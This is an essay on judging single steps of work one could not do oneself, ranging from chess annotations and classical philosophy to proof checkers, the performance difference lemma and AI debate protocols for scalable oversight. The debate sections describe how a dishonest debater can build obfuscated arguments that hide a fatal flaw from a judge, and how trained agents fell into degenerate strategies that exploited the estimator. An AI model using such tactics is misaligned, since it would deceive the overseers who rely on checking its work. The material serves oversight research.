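# Judging single steps of tasks one cannot complete

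## What it means to judge a step and to complete a task

People often judge single actions in tasks they could not complete themselves. A club chess player comments on a grandmaster's move, and a junior developer reviews a stronger colleague's code. Their judgments are sometimes clearly right and sometimes worthless. The difference matters in AI safety because AI systems now finish work that their supervisors could not do, while people still supervise much of it one action at a time.

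A *step* is one action or line of reasoning that somebody can judge before the task is finished. The *performer* is the person or AI system that carries out the task, and the *judge* is the person or system that rates the performer's steps.

In a 1956 chess game in Amsterdam, Tigran Petrosian, later world champion, had a totally winning position against David Bronstein, who had spent his last seven turns moving a knight back and forth. Then the knight attacked Petrosian's queen. As Russell Enterprises' *In Honor of Iron Tigran* recounts, Petrosian did not notice and left the queen where it stood. Bronstein took it and Petrosian resigned. Any club player in the hall could have seen the mistake, though Petrosian would have beaten that player nearly every time. Two rounds later, against Boris Spassky, Petrosian pushed a pawn one square to break up Black's pawn chain. The column praises the push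 as well timed, but a club player could not have confirmed that by looking at the board.

### Local correctness and the value of a step

A step is *locally correct* if it is right given only what came before it. The clearest example is an inference in a proof, which either follows from the earlier lines or doesn't, whatever the author writes next. The *value* of a step is how much it raises or lowers the probability that the whole task succeeds, which depends on what the performer does afterwards. A valid inference can have no value if it doesn't help complete the proof.

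Strictly speaking, legality is the only local correctness in chess, and Petrosian's move was legal. To say "he left his queen hanging" is already to judge the move's value, but only by looking one reply ahead and counting the pieces. That shortcut usually works, but it can reject a good move or approve a bad one. In Australia in 1983, Rolf Lundquist deliberately gave up his queen to force checkmate three moves later. A club player looking one reply ahead would have condemned the move. The same player would have approved of Murray Chandler's capture against Susan Polgar in Biel in 1987. Polgar, in a lost position, put a knight where Chandler's pawn could take it. He took it, she moved her king into the corner instead of recapturing, and the game ended in a draw, although several other moves would have kept Chandler's win.

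The value of a step also depends on who will complete the task. A pawn sacrifice that wins for a grandmaster may lose for a club player who cannot carry out the attack it makes possible. So a judge who asks "could I win from here?" may misjudge the move if someone else will finish the game.

When a player is much stronger than everyone watching, it is hard to tell whether a move that looks bad is actually a mistake. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described an early move by the program in the last game that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new idea. The commentators went back and forth over who was ahead until close to the end, and AlphaGo won. The win does not show whether the move was good, since a strong player can win despite a bad move.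 Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, uses chess to make the general point that the result of a game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move.

### Ranking performers and approving steps

Step judgments have two uses. *Ranking* uses many judgments to decide which performer is better, while *approval* uses one judgment to accept or reject one step. The same judge can be good enough for ranking but far too weak for approval.

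Scoring a judge requires comparing the judgments with a *reference standard*, a stronger source such as a chess engine or a final diagnosis. The *hit rate* is the share of bad steps that the judge flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good steps that the judge flags. Here are invented figures for a judge who looks at 1,000 steps by one performer.

| Reference standard | Judge flags the step | Judge accepts the step | Total |
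| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad step | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good step | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%, and the false alarm rate is 180 out of 900, or 20%. That sounds decent. But only 70 of the 250 flags are deserved, so any single flag is more likely wrong than right, and 30 bad steps still get through. Of the accepted steps 96% are good, against 90% before anyone checked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement "verifier gain" when they apply it to whole solutions; in the table it comes to six percentage points. (They count acceptance as the positive verdict, so their "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which is one minus the hit rate.)

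If the same judge reviews 1,000 steps by a weaker performer who gets 200 of them wrong, the judge flags 140 of the bad steps and 160 of the good ones. That makes 300 flags, compared with 250 for the stronger performer. If the judge's errors are independent, the judge will rank the two performers in the wrong order in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. The judge is therefore useful for ranking performers, even though it is wrong too often to be given a veto over single steps.

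The sum works only if the judge is equally strict with both performers, and this condition matters most when the performer is stronger than the judge. If the stronger performer plays stranger moves, and the judge wrongly flags 30% of the good ones instead of 20%, that performer collects 340 flags and looks worse than the weaker one. Collecting more judgments only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

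### Must a judge be able to do the work?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates takes the strict view that only a doctor can test another doctor. Critias has proposed that temperance is knowledge of what one knows and does not know, and Socrates asks whether a person with that knowledge could recognise a real doctor. To test a doctor as a doctor, one would have to consider whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does is right, and both require medical knowledge. The temperate man therefore cannot tell a doctor who knows medicine from one who "does not know but pretends or thinks he does". Socrates makes this argument to refute a definition, which is a reason not to read it as a finished theory of expertise.

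Aristotle uses the same example of the doctor in *Politics*, Book III, chapter 11, where he asks whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and call them to account. He raises the objection that physicians should answer to physicians. One of his replies is that the power to judge medicine belongs as much to an intelligent person who has studied it as to its professors. Another is that many ordinary people together may judge as well as the expert or better, because some understand one part and some another. He also argues that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

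The two texts conflict less than they seem to, because Socrates asks about steps (the doctor's individual words and acts), while Aristotle's guest judges the finished dinner. The cook can learn little from the guest's verdict about whether the salt should have gone in an hour earlier. The real challenge to Socrates is the educated amateur, who judges the practice itself. One example is the club player in Amsterdam, who was right about the queen.

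### Why judging might be easier than doing

One modern argument for the amateur is that the performer has to find a good step among a great many possible ones, while the judge has only one candidate to examine. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, argues that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. Doing then differs from judging only in the work of searching. Whether a clever method can always avoid that work is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science.

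Solving a hard Sudoku may take a long search, while checking a completed grid only requires going through its rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models as solvers and as checkers on nine sets of problems. Checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions that require specialist knowledge or knowledge of the world, because for those questions the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver.

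The judge may also have a tool or a rule for checking the step. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) calls such checks "bounded". For example, a student who could never have solved a differential equation can substitute a proposed solution into it and see whether it fits. Other checks are "unbounded", such as deciding whether a growth process follows an exponential or a logistic law. The student then needs roughly the competence required to build the model, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

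Osano classes the validity of a proof step as an unbounded check, so even local correctness can be hard to judge. Whether the step follows depends only on the earlier lines, but a written proof leaves gaps, and the reader must know enough to fill them. Osano cites research in which undergraduates judged proofs by format and use of symbols instead of logical structure. The check becomes bounded only when somebody writes the proof in a formal language that a computer can test line by line.

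People can pick a name from a list when they cannot recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that they recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to reproduce it. Such recognition is weaker evidence than it seems that people can judge steps they could not produce, because someone choosing from a list knows that one of the options is right, while someone approving a single step has no list and no such guarantee. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that choosing under this guarantee is strictly easier than deciding whether one given answer is correct.

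### Why it might not be

Judging a step can even be harder than performing one. *Answer Matching* illustrates this with a dartboard, which gets easier to hit as it grows, though its exact edge can still be hard to draw. When many steps would work, the performer needs only one and can choose one he understands, but the judge has to assess whichever step he is given, including borderline cases. A grandmaster with ten winning moves can play the simplest, while a judge who may be shown any of the ten, or another move that only looks winning, needs to understand far more of the position.

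Judging a step's value also requires foresight. The judge must work out what follows from the step, which brings back the search that judging was supposed to avoid. If the performer saw six moves further than the judge, the judge may reject a good step or accept a bad one because he can't see far enough ahead to know where it leads.

Judges may not share the performer's assumptions, an advantage that has little to do with strength. In a chess game in Tbilisi in 1937, Viacheslav Ragozin left a rook where Archil Ebralidze could take it. Both players believed that a bishop check would punish the capture, and neither noticed that the bishop would be unable to move. Spectators, who had not convinced themselves that the check would work, shouted at Ebralidze to take the rook. He thought for about fifteen minutes as they shouted, and did not take it.

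Lu and colleagues found something similar in language models. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more readily it accepted wrong answers, and checking helped most when the two models came from different families. A model's accuracy as a checker also tended to rise with its accuracy as a solver.

The evidence from models on judging single steps is encouraging but easy to overinterpret. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a test in which three models checked the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The models consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right. This is a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would agree with the annotators on all the correct ones, and so would match the share of steps the model had got right.

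### Why the question matters for AI

Much of current AI training rests on the belief that checking work is easier than producing it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this belief as a working premise of methods that generate many answers and keep the best. It also underlies process supervision, where a model gets training feedback on each step. How far the belief holds for human overseers matters more now that AI systems do things no overseer could.

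In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked it out with the company's AI model Claude. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and would take nearly seven years to read at a hundred pages a day. But it is also written as millions of lines in Lean, a language for proofs that lets a program check every line for local correctness.

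*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) questions this arrangement because, if an AI's formal proof is too long to inspect, people must trust the system they wanted to evaluate. I think that is too pessimistic when the checking program is separate from the AI, though people still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) covers another of Claude's results, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The auditors, from Go Check Yourself, ran the proof through three independent checkers and then confirmed that its formal statement matched the original problem. The first paper's other objection, that many important tasks resist formalisation, is harder to answer.

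Most of what AI agents do on a computer is of that kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to ask users for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Hyrax, Anthropic made automated checking the default on several plans in August 2026, but it remained opt-in on enterprise plans and through the programming interface. A user who has to approve commands and file changes is in the same position as the club player. A command that deletes the wrong folder is like the hanging queen. A change to how two parts of a program share data is closer to the quiet pawn move, since its effects may appear only weeks later.

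Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure doesn't tell us their hit rate (the share of harmful commands they reject) or their false alarm rate (the share of harmless commands they reject). If 3% of the commands were harmful, users who rejected exactly those would have a hit rate of 100%, while users who rejected 3% of commands at random would have a hit rate of 3%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which commands were harmful.

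## Mathematical arguments about when good steps make a good result

If the premises of a proof are true and every inference is valid, the conclusion is true, however long the proof is, because each inference starts from true statements and so yields another. A judge who can recognise a valid inference can therefore certify a proof he could never have found. Most tasks offer no such guarantee, because the value of a step depends on what happens afterwards. But mathematics can still show what a judge of single steps can promise about the result, and under which assumptions.

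### Proof checkers

A program like Lean's kernel only judges local correctness. It accepts or rejects each inference in a formal proof and does nothing to find the proof. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that no human-readable paper came with it.

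The certificate followed a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs in different programming languages had accepted the exported proof. Formal proofs, which take set theory for granted, show that two of these programs would never let a false proof through. Other tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted that statement.

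Using several checkers helps because any one of them may have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted (Lean, 2026). An outside checker did not share this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report. So even in formal proof, the guarantee depends on the judge correctly recognising valid inferences.

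Someone must also confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which should state that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of it, but a statement weaker than the intended theorem can have a valid proof.

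OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem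 false. In Osano's terms, millions of bounded checks are now done by machine, but people still have to check the statement, which is an unbounded check.

### Adding up the value of steps

Outside formal proofs, the judge has to estimate value. The basic theorem about this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the theorem, now called the performance difference lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It compares two policies, or ways of choosing steps.

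Let π be the judge's policy and π′ the performer's. J(π) is the chance that the judge would complete the task alone, and J(π′) is the performer's chance. From any position s, the judge has some chance V^π(s) of completing the task. If somebody takes step a in that position and the judge then takes over, his chance is Q^π(s, a). The *advantage* of the step is the difference, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). For a task of n steps, the lemma is

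J(π′) − J(π) = E[A^π(s₁, a₁) + A^π(s₂, a₂) + … + A^π(sₙ, aₙ)]

where E stands for the average over many runs in which the performer takes every step. In words, the performer's lead over the judge equals the average total advantage of the performer's steps, measured by the judge's own chances. Kakade and Langford state it for tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards count for less. The plain sum for a fixed number of steps appears as an exercise in a teaching note, *Performance Difference Lemma*.

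The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Suppose the judge would have a 20% chance from the starting position. The performer takes a step after which the judge's chance would be 35%, then one after which it would be 30%, then one that completes the task. The changes are +15, −5 and +70 percentage points, which add up to 80, the distance from 20% to 100%. If the last step had lost the game instead, they would have added up to −20. The total is always the result minus the judge's starting chance, so its average is the performer's success rate minus the judge's. (Luck and opponents' replies also move the judge's chance, but Q^π already averages over them, so they cancel out.)

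Therefore, a performer whose every step has an advantage of at least zero does at least as well as the judge. The judge only needs to know that each step leaves him no worse off than before, even if he didn't think of the step and doesn't know why it is good.

In practice he has to estimate the advantage. If his estimates can be wrong by up to δ, a step he scores at zero may actually lose δ, and n such steps may lose nδ. Over 100 steps, an error of one percentage point per step allows a loss of 100 points, so nothing is guaranteed. An error of a tenth of a point allows a loss of 10 points. Kakade and Langford quote a similar bound for a policy that always picks the step with the highest estimated value. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the policy may lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. For γ = 0.99, which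 roughly means looking 100 steps ahead, the bound is 198ε.

These are worst cases, which require nearly all the errors to point in the same direction. Random errors would largely cancel out over a long task. The worst case becomes more likely when the performer chooses steps to score highly with the judge, because the highest-scoring steps tend to be those the judge overrates.

The judge also has to be accurate in the positions that the performer reaches, because the lemma averages over those, and they may be rare in the judge's own experience. Kakade and Langford describe this kind of "measure mismatch", in which a policy can seem nearly impossible to improve in the positions it usually visits and still fall far short of the best policy, which visits different ones. If some type of position arises in 1% of a club player's games and half of a grandmaster's, the club player's errors in judging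 it matter 50 times as much when he judges the grandmaster's games as when he judges his own.

### Who will finish the task?

The judge's own chances are often the wrong measure of a stronger player's move. Suppose that an expert has to choose between two moves, and these are the chances of winning after each:

| | The expert continues | The judge continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After move A | 90% | 20% |
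| After move B | 60% | 50% |

A judge who imagines finishing the game himself prefers B. He is right if he will have to finish it, but if the expert will, following his preference lowers her chance of winning by 30 percentage points.

This is consistent with the lemma, which guarantees only that the expert will do at least as well as the judge would. Suppose the judge's chance of winning before the move was 40%. By his own values, A then has an advantage of −20 points and B has one of +10. If he vetoes A, the expert plays B and wins 60% of the time, which is better than his 40%. If she plays A, she wins 90% of the time, 50 points more than he would, so her later moves must together gain 70 points on average to make up for the 20 that A appears to lose. An excellent game can therefore include moves with negative advantages, which matters much less for ranking players by their totals than for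 approving a single move.

The choice is less clear when the performer might hand over the task partway, as an AI agent may do when it gets stuck. If the expert hands over to the judge with probability h straight after the move, A wins with probability 0.9 − 0.7h and B with probability 0.6 − 0.1h, so A is better as long as h is below one half. A supervisor who expects to take over fairly often has a good reason to prefer steps he could continue from, but in this example B is the better choice only if a handover is more likely than not.

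A very weak judge may see no difference between good and bad steps. Kakade and Langford describe a row of positions in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 positions, someone who chooses at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. A judge who scored a step by continuing at random from it for any practical length of time would nearly always fail, whether the step was right or wrong, and would score both kinds at about zero. For the same reason, when researchers label steps by letting a language model finish the solution, the labels depend on that model's skill.

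The judge could try to fix this by estimating the performer's chances instead of his own, but he would then have to predict moves that he could not find himself, and the lemma does not show how to do that.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 100 steps, 2% of the performer's steps are bad, and errors occur independently. The chance of a flawless run is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If a judge catches 80% of the bad steps and gets them corrected, only 0.4% of steps remain bad, and the chance rises to 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. In general, the chance of a flawless run is (1 − p(1 − h))ⁿ, where p is the share of bad steps, h is the judge's hit rate and n is the number of steps.

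An imperfect judge can therefore help a great deal. Without a judge, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half after 35 steps. With a judge who catches 80% of errors, that takes 173 steps, so the performer can attempt tasks about five times as long at the same risk.

The drawback is false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the good steps, a run of 100 steps produces on average 4.9 wrong flags and 1.6 right ones, so about three flags in four are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises as the performer improves. If only 0.2% of the steps were bad, about 97% of the flags would be wrong, even though the judge would be as good as before at telling good steps from bad ones. Anyone receiving such flags would be tempted to ignore them.

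The 67% figure also depends on the assumptions that false alarms do no harm and that every correction works. Both are doubtful when the judge is weaker than the performer. The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping 100 steps and 2% of them bad.

| Checking arrangement | Chance of a flawless run |
| --- | --- |
| No judge | 13% |
| One judge with an 80% hit rate | 67% |
| The same judge, with a 5% false alarm rate, when one needless correction in ten spoils a good step | 41% |
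| Two judges with 80% hit rates who miss errors independently | 92% |
| Two judges with 80% hit rates who miss the same errors | 67% |
| One judge whose hit rate is only 30% on the errors this performer makes | 24% |

The calculation depends on independence in several places. A second judge adds 25 points if he misses different errors and nothing if he misses the same ones. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that checking helped most when the solver and the checker came from different model families. The last row is the most worrying for a judge of stronger performers, because a hit rate measured on ordinary mistakes may not carry over to the rarer, subtler mistakes that such performers still make.

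Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose the same 2% arises because one run in ten contains 20 bad steps and the other nine contain none. Then 90% of the runs are flawless without any judge. A judge who catches 80% of errors would catch all 20 in only about 1% of the bad runs, so he would hardly raise the number of flawless runs. But he would very likely notice that something was wrong, and a supervisor who stopped the run at that point would gain far more than one who corrected the flagged steps and carried on.

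A task can often succeed even if some steps are wrong. A programmer can often undo a bad change an hour later, and a chess player can survive an inaccuracy. But one invalid line breaks a proof as written. If each of Alpöge's 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that they were all right would be about one in 24 million. A proof of that length is worth believing only because the checkers went through every line and any errors they make are not random in this way.

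### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Most arguments are not written in Lean, and a human judge can only look at a small part of a long one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate as a way to choose that part. Two AI systems argue about an answer, break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims, and let a person judge the last one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. They trace the function to a library call and disagree about whether the library's documentation matches the version in use. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

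This works if the opponent can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests with human debaters and judges in which the opponent often could not. A dishonest debater could build an argument in which each step looked plausible but one contained a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could say only that every step had a small chance of being the bad one.

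RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but finding them would take an infeasible amount of computation. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones. A judge who checks one of the final claims will almost always find it correct, because very few of the ranges contain a factor.

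Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof of the quick test. If people have looked for a mistake in an easy proof and found none, that is decent evidence that it has none. The physics questions in their tests were harder to deal with because the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike.

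In a general recipe for an obfuscated argument, a debater starts with an answer he has to defend. He picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. Eventually he is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that he can derive whatever he likes from them. He can do all this without knowing which of his claims are false.

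A judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are right. If just one step is flawed, checking a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison and found that the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about the smallest claims to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

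The guarantee for valid proofs still holds, because an obfuscated argument contains a false or invalid step that a judge would find by checking every step correctly. But nobody can check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that a person could check may be too long even for an AI to write, although the AI's own version is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find one flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

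### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer asking the honest side to find the flaw. In their protocol, a prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the last round, when a person judges a claim small enough to judge directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly and loses if she did not. Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the protocol compares each of Bob's estimates with the probability implied by his estimates for the next set of subclaims.

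Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Her gains stay tiny, so Bob can now defeat her by honestly stating his uncertainty.

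An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could assign low probabilities to true claims. If she knows the right answers, she can follow his largest error until he contradicts himself or the human judge contradicts him. The stakes rise each round so that her final winnings outweigh her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a suitable estimator, Bob, who needs only moderately more computation than she does. The bound on this computation is moderate only when q, the number of subclaims per round, is small, because it contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs access to the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find a suitable Bob instead.

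To win, the honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that may come up, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means that some answers can change without changing the conclusion. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 necessary inferences has a ρ of 100, because a single failure breaks it.

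If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, including the correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. The protection against a dishonest prover does not require stability, so an unstable argument can lead the protocol to reject a true claim but not to accept a false one. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That division seems sensible, but it leaves out long chains of necessary steps that nobody can formalise, such as, quite possibly, a plan for a large software project.

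The main theorem in the 2025 version of the theory contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed in a July 2026 revision. The mistake was in the definition of stability. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, made a related complaint about the 2025 version, which obtained stability from a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. Ten studies that share one faulty data set, for example, are not independent. The corrected definition requires the conclusion to be stable however the errors are correlated, which closes the logical gap but makes the condition harder to meet.

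*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with something simpler. Alice breaks up her claim as before. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive, or he can pick a subclaim at random, with suitable weights, for the next round. If Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support her when at most half do, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false claim would be enough to overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

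With three rounds and a ρ of 4, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it. With 99 papers a round, going through every claim would mean checking nearly a million. In the new protocol, the honest strategy is best on each question, whatever the opponent does, while the earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people only to answer questions. Checking a fragile argument therefore takes many questions under any such protocol, on the order of 125,000 for a ρ of 50 and three rounds.

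Training AI systems on these games need not lead them to an honest equilibrium, even when one exists. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games, and the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. This result concerns particular training runs and does not contradict the theorems.

The theorems also treat the human judge's answers about the smallest claims as correct by definition, so a mistake that people make consistently counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that still need work.

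## Chess annotations checked against stronger engines

The theorems about debate assume that a person judges small claims correctly. Chess offers a way to test such judgments. Masters have published their opinions of single moves for well over a century, and anyone can now check those opinions with an engine (a chess-playing program) far stronger than the masters.

An annotator adds comments and symbols to the moves of a game. "?" marks a mistake, "??" a blunder, "!" a good move, "!!" a brilliant one, "?!" a dubious one and "!?" an interesting one. An engine searches ahead and gives the position a numerical evaluation in pawns, so +1.00 means that White's advantage is worth about one pawn. A move's score is how much evaluation it loses compared with the engine's top move. If the top move would keep White at +0.60 and White plays a move that leaves +0.10, that move loses half a pawn.

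An engine's evaluation is only an estimate of a move's value. Haworth, Biswas and Regan (2015), in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, point out that evaluations differ between engines and change as the search deepens. Tables of perfect play provide an infallible standard, but only for endgames with few pieces.

### Alekhine's notes to New York 1924

Alexander Alekhine played in the New York tournament of 1924, wrote the book about it, and became world champion three years later. In *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, Kingston used the engine Rybka 3, with no time limit, to check the games and Alekhine's notes. He reported only differences he considered significant, such as an overlooked win or a good move that Alekhine had called bad, and ignored differences of half a pawn. For doubtful endgames he consulted an expert and, where he could, the tables of perfect play.

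Alekhine's judgment held up much more often than not, but about two-thirds of the 110 games needed comment. These findings are compatible: if the notes to each game contained 30 claims, each with an independent 3.6% chance of being wrong, about two-thirds of the games would have at least one error. Kingston counted games, not claims, so we can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate from his results.

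Kingston called some of the errors "howlers". In a note to game 2, Alekhine described a line as an immediate draw because Black would repeat moves, but Black can instead win a piece by pushing a pawn, as in a well-known beginner's trap. In a note to game 9, he recommended that Black capture a rook with a pawn, which lets White force a quick mate.

Alekhine also blamed the wrong moves. In game 2 he criticised one of his own moves, though Rybka's analysis shows it was the best available. In game 5 he was sure that Black's 46th move was the fatal error, but Black could probably still have held the game until his 51st. Alekhine knew who had won when he wrote the notes, which can lead to judging moves by the game's outcome, or what chess writers call annotating by result.

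Kingston thinks that Alekhine would never have made some of these mistakes at the board. Many come near the end of a long variation, and checking every variation by hand would have taken hours or days. In the same kind of check, Alekhine was about as accurate as Emanuel Lasker, Euwe and Bronstein, and only Botvinnik and Fischer were markedly better. So playing at the highest level did not make an annotator reliable on each move. Kingston's check was limited, though, because much of Alekhine's commentary concerned long-term strategy, which Kingston considered largely beyond the engine's competence.

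### A weaker engine ranks the world champions

The chess engine Rybka 3 was stronger than Alekhine, but Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, used an engine weaker than many of the players it judged. They wanted to compare champions of different eras by their moves instead of their results (*Computers choose*, 2006). Chess ratings are based on results against rated opponents. Their engine, Crafty, was rated about 2620, while world champions since 1972 have been rated around 2800.

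Guid and Bratko analysed more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches between 1886 and 2006, involving fourteen champions. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) describes the method. They started at move 12 of each game to avoid rewarding later champions for their knowledge of openings. The chess engine Crafty searched 12 plies ahead, where a ply is one player's turn, and each champion's score was the average amount by which his moves lowered the evaluation. They left out positions in which Crafty evaluated both the champion's move and its own top choice at more than two pawns in either side's favour, because a player who is clearly winning may sensibly choose a safe move over the best one.

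José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with an average loss of 0.101 pawns, just ahead of Vladimir Kramnik. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, came last. But Capablanca liked quiet positions, in which it is easier to avoid mistakes. Guid and Bratko therefore measured each position's difficulty by how often, and by how much, Crafty's preferred move changed as it searched deeper. They then estimated how the champions would have scored had they all faced the same mix of difficulty. The table gives these estimates for six champions, using the mix from the games of Mikhail Tal, a famous attacking player.

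| Champion | Average loss in his own games (pawns) | Expected loss with Tal's mix of difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Kramnik | 0.107 | 0.109 |
| Karpov | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Kasparov | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Fischer | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| Steinitz | 0.226 | 0.228 |

After the adjustment, Kramnik ranks first and Bobby Fischer rises from eleventh of the fourteen to fifth. The order changes more than one would like, but both measures put Capablanca and Kramnik at the top and Steinitz at the bottom.

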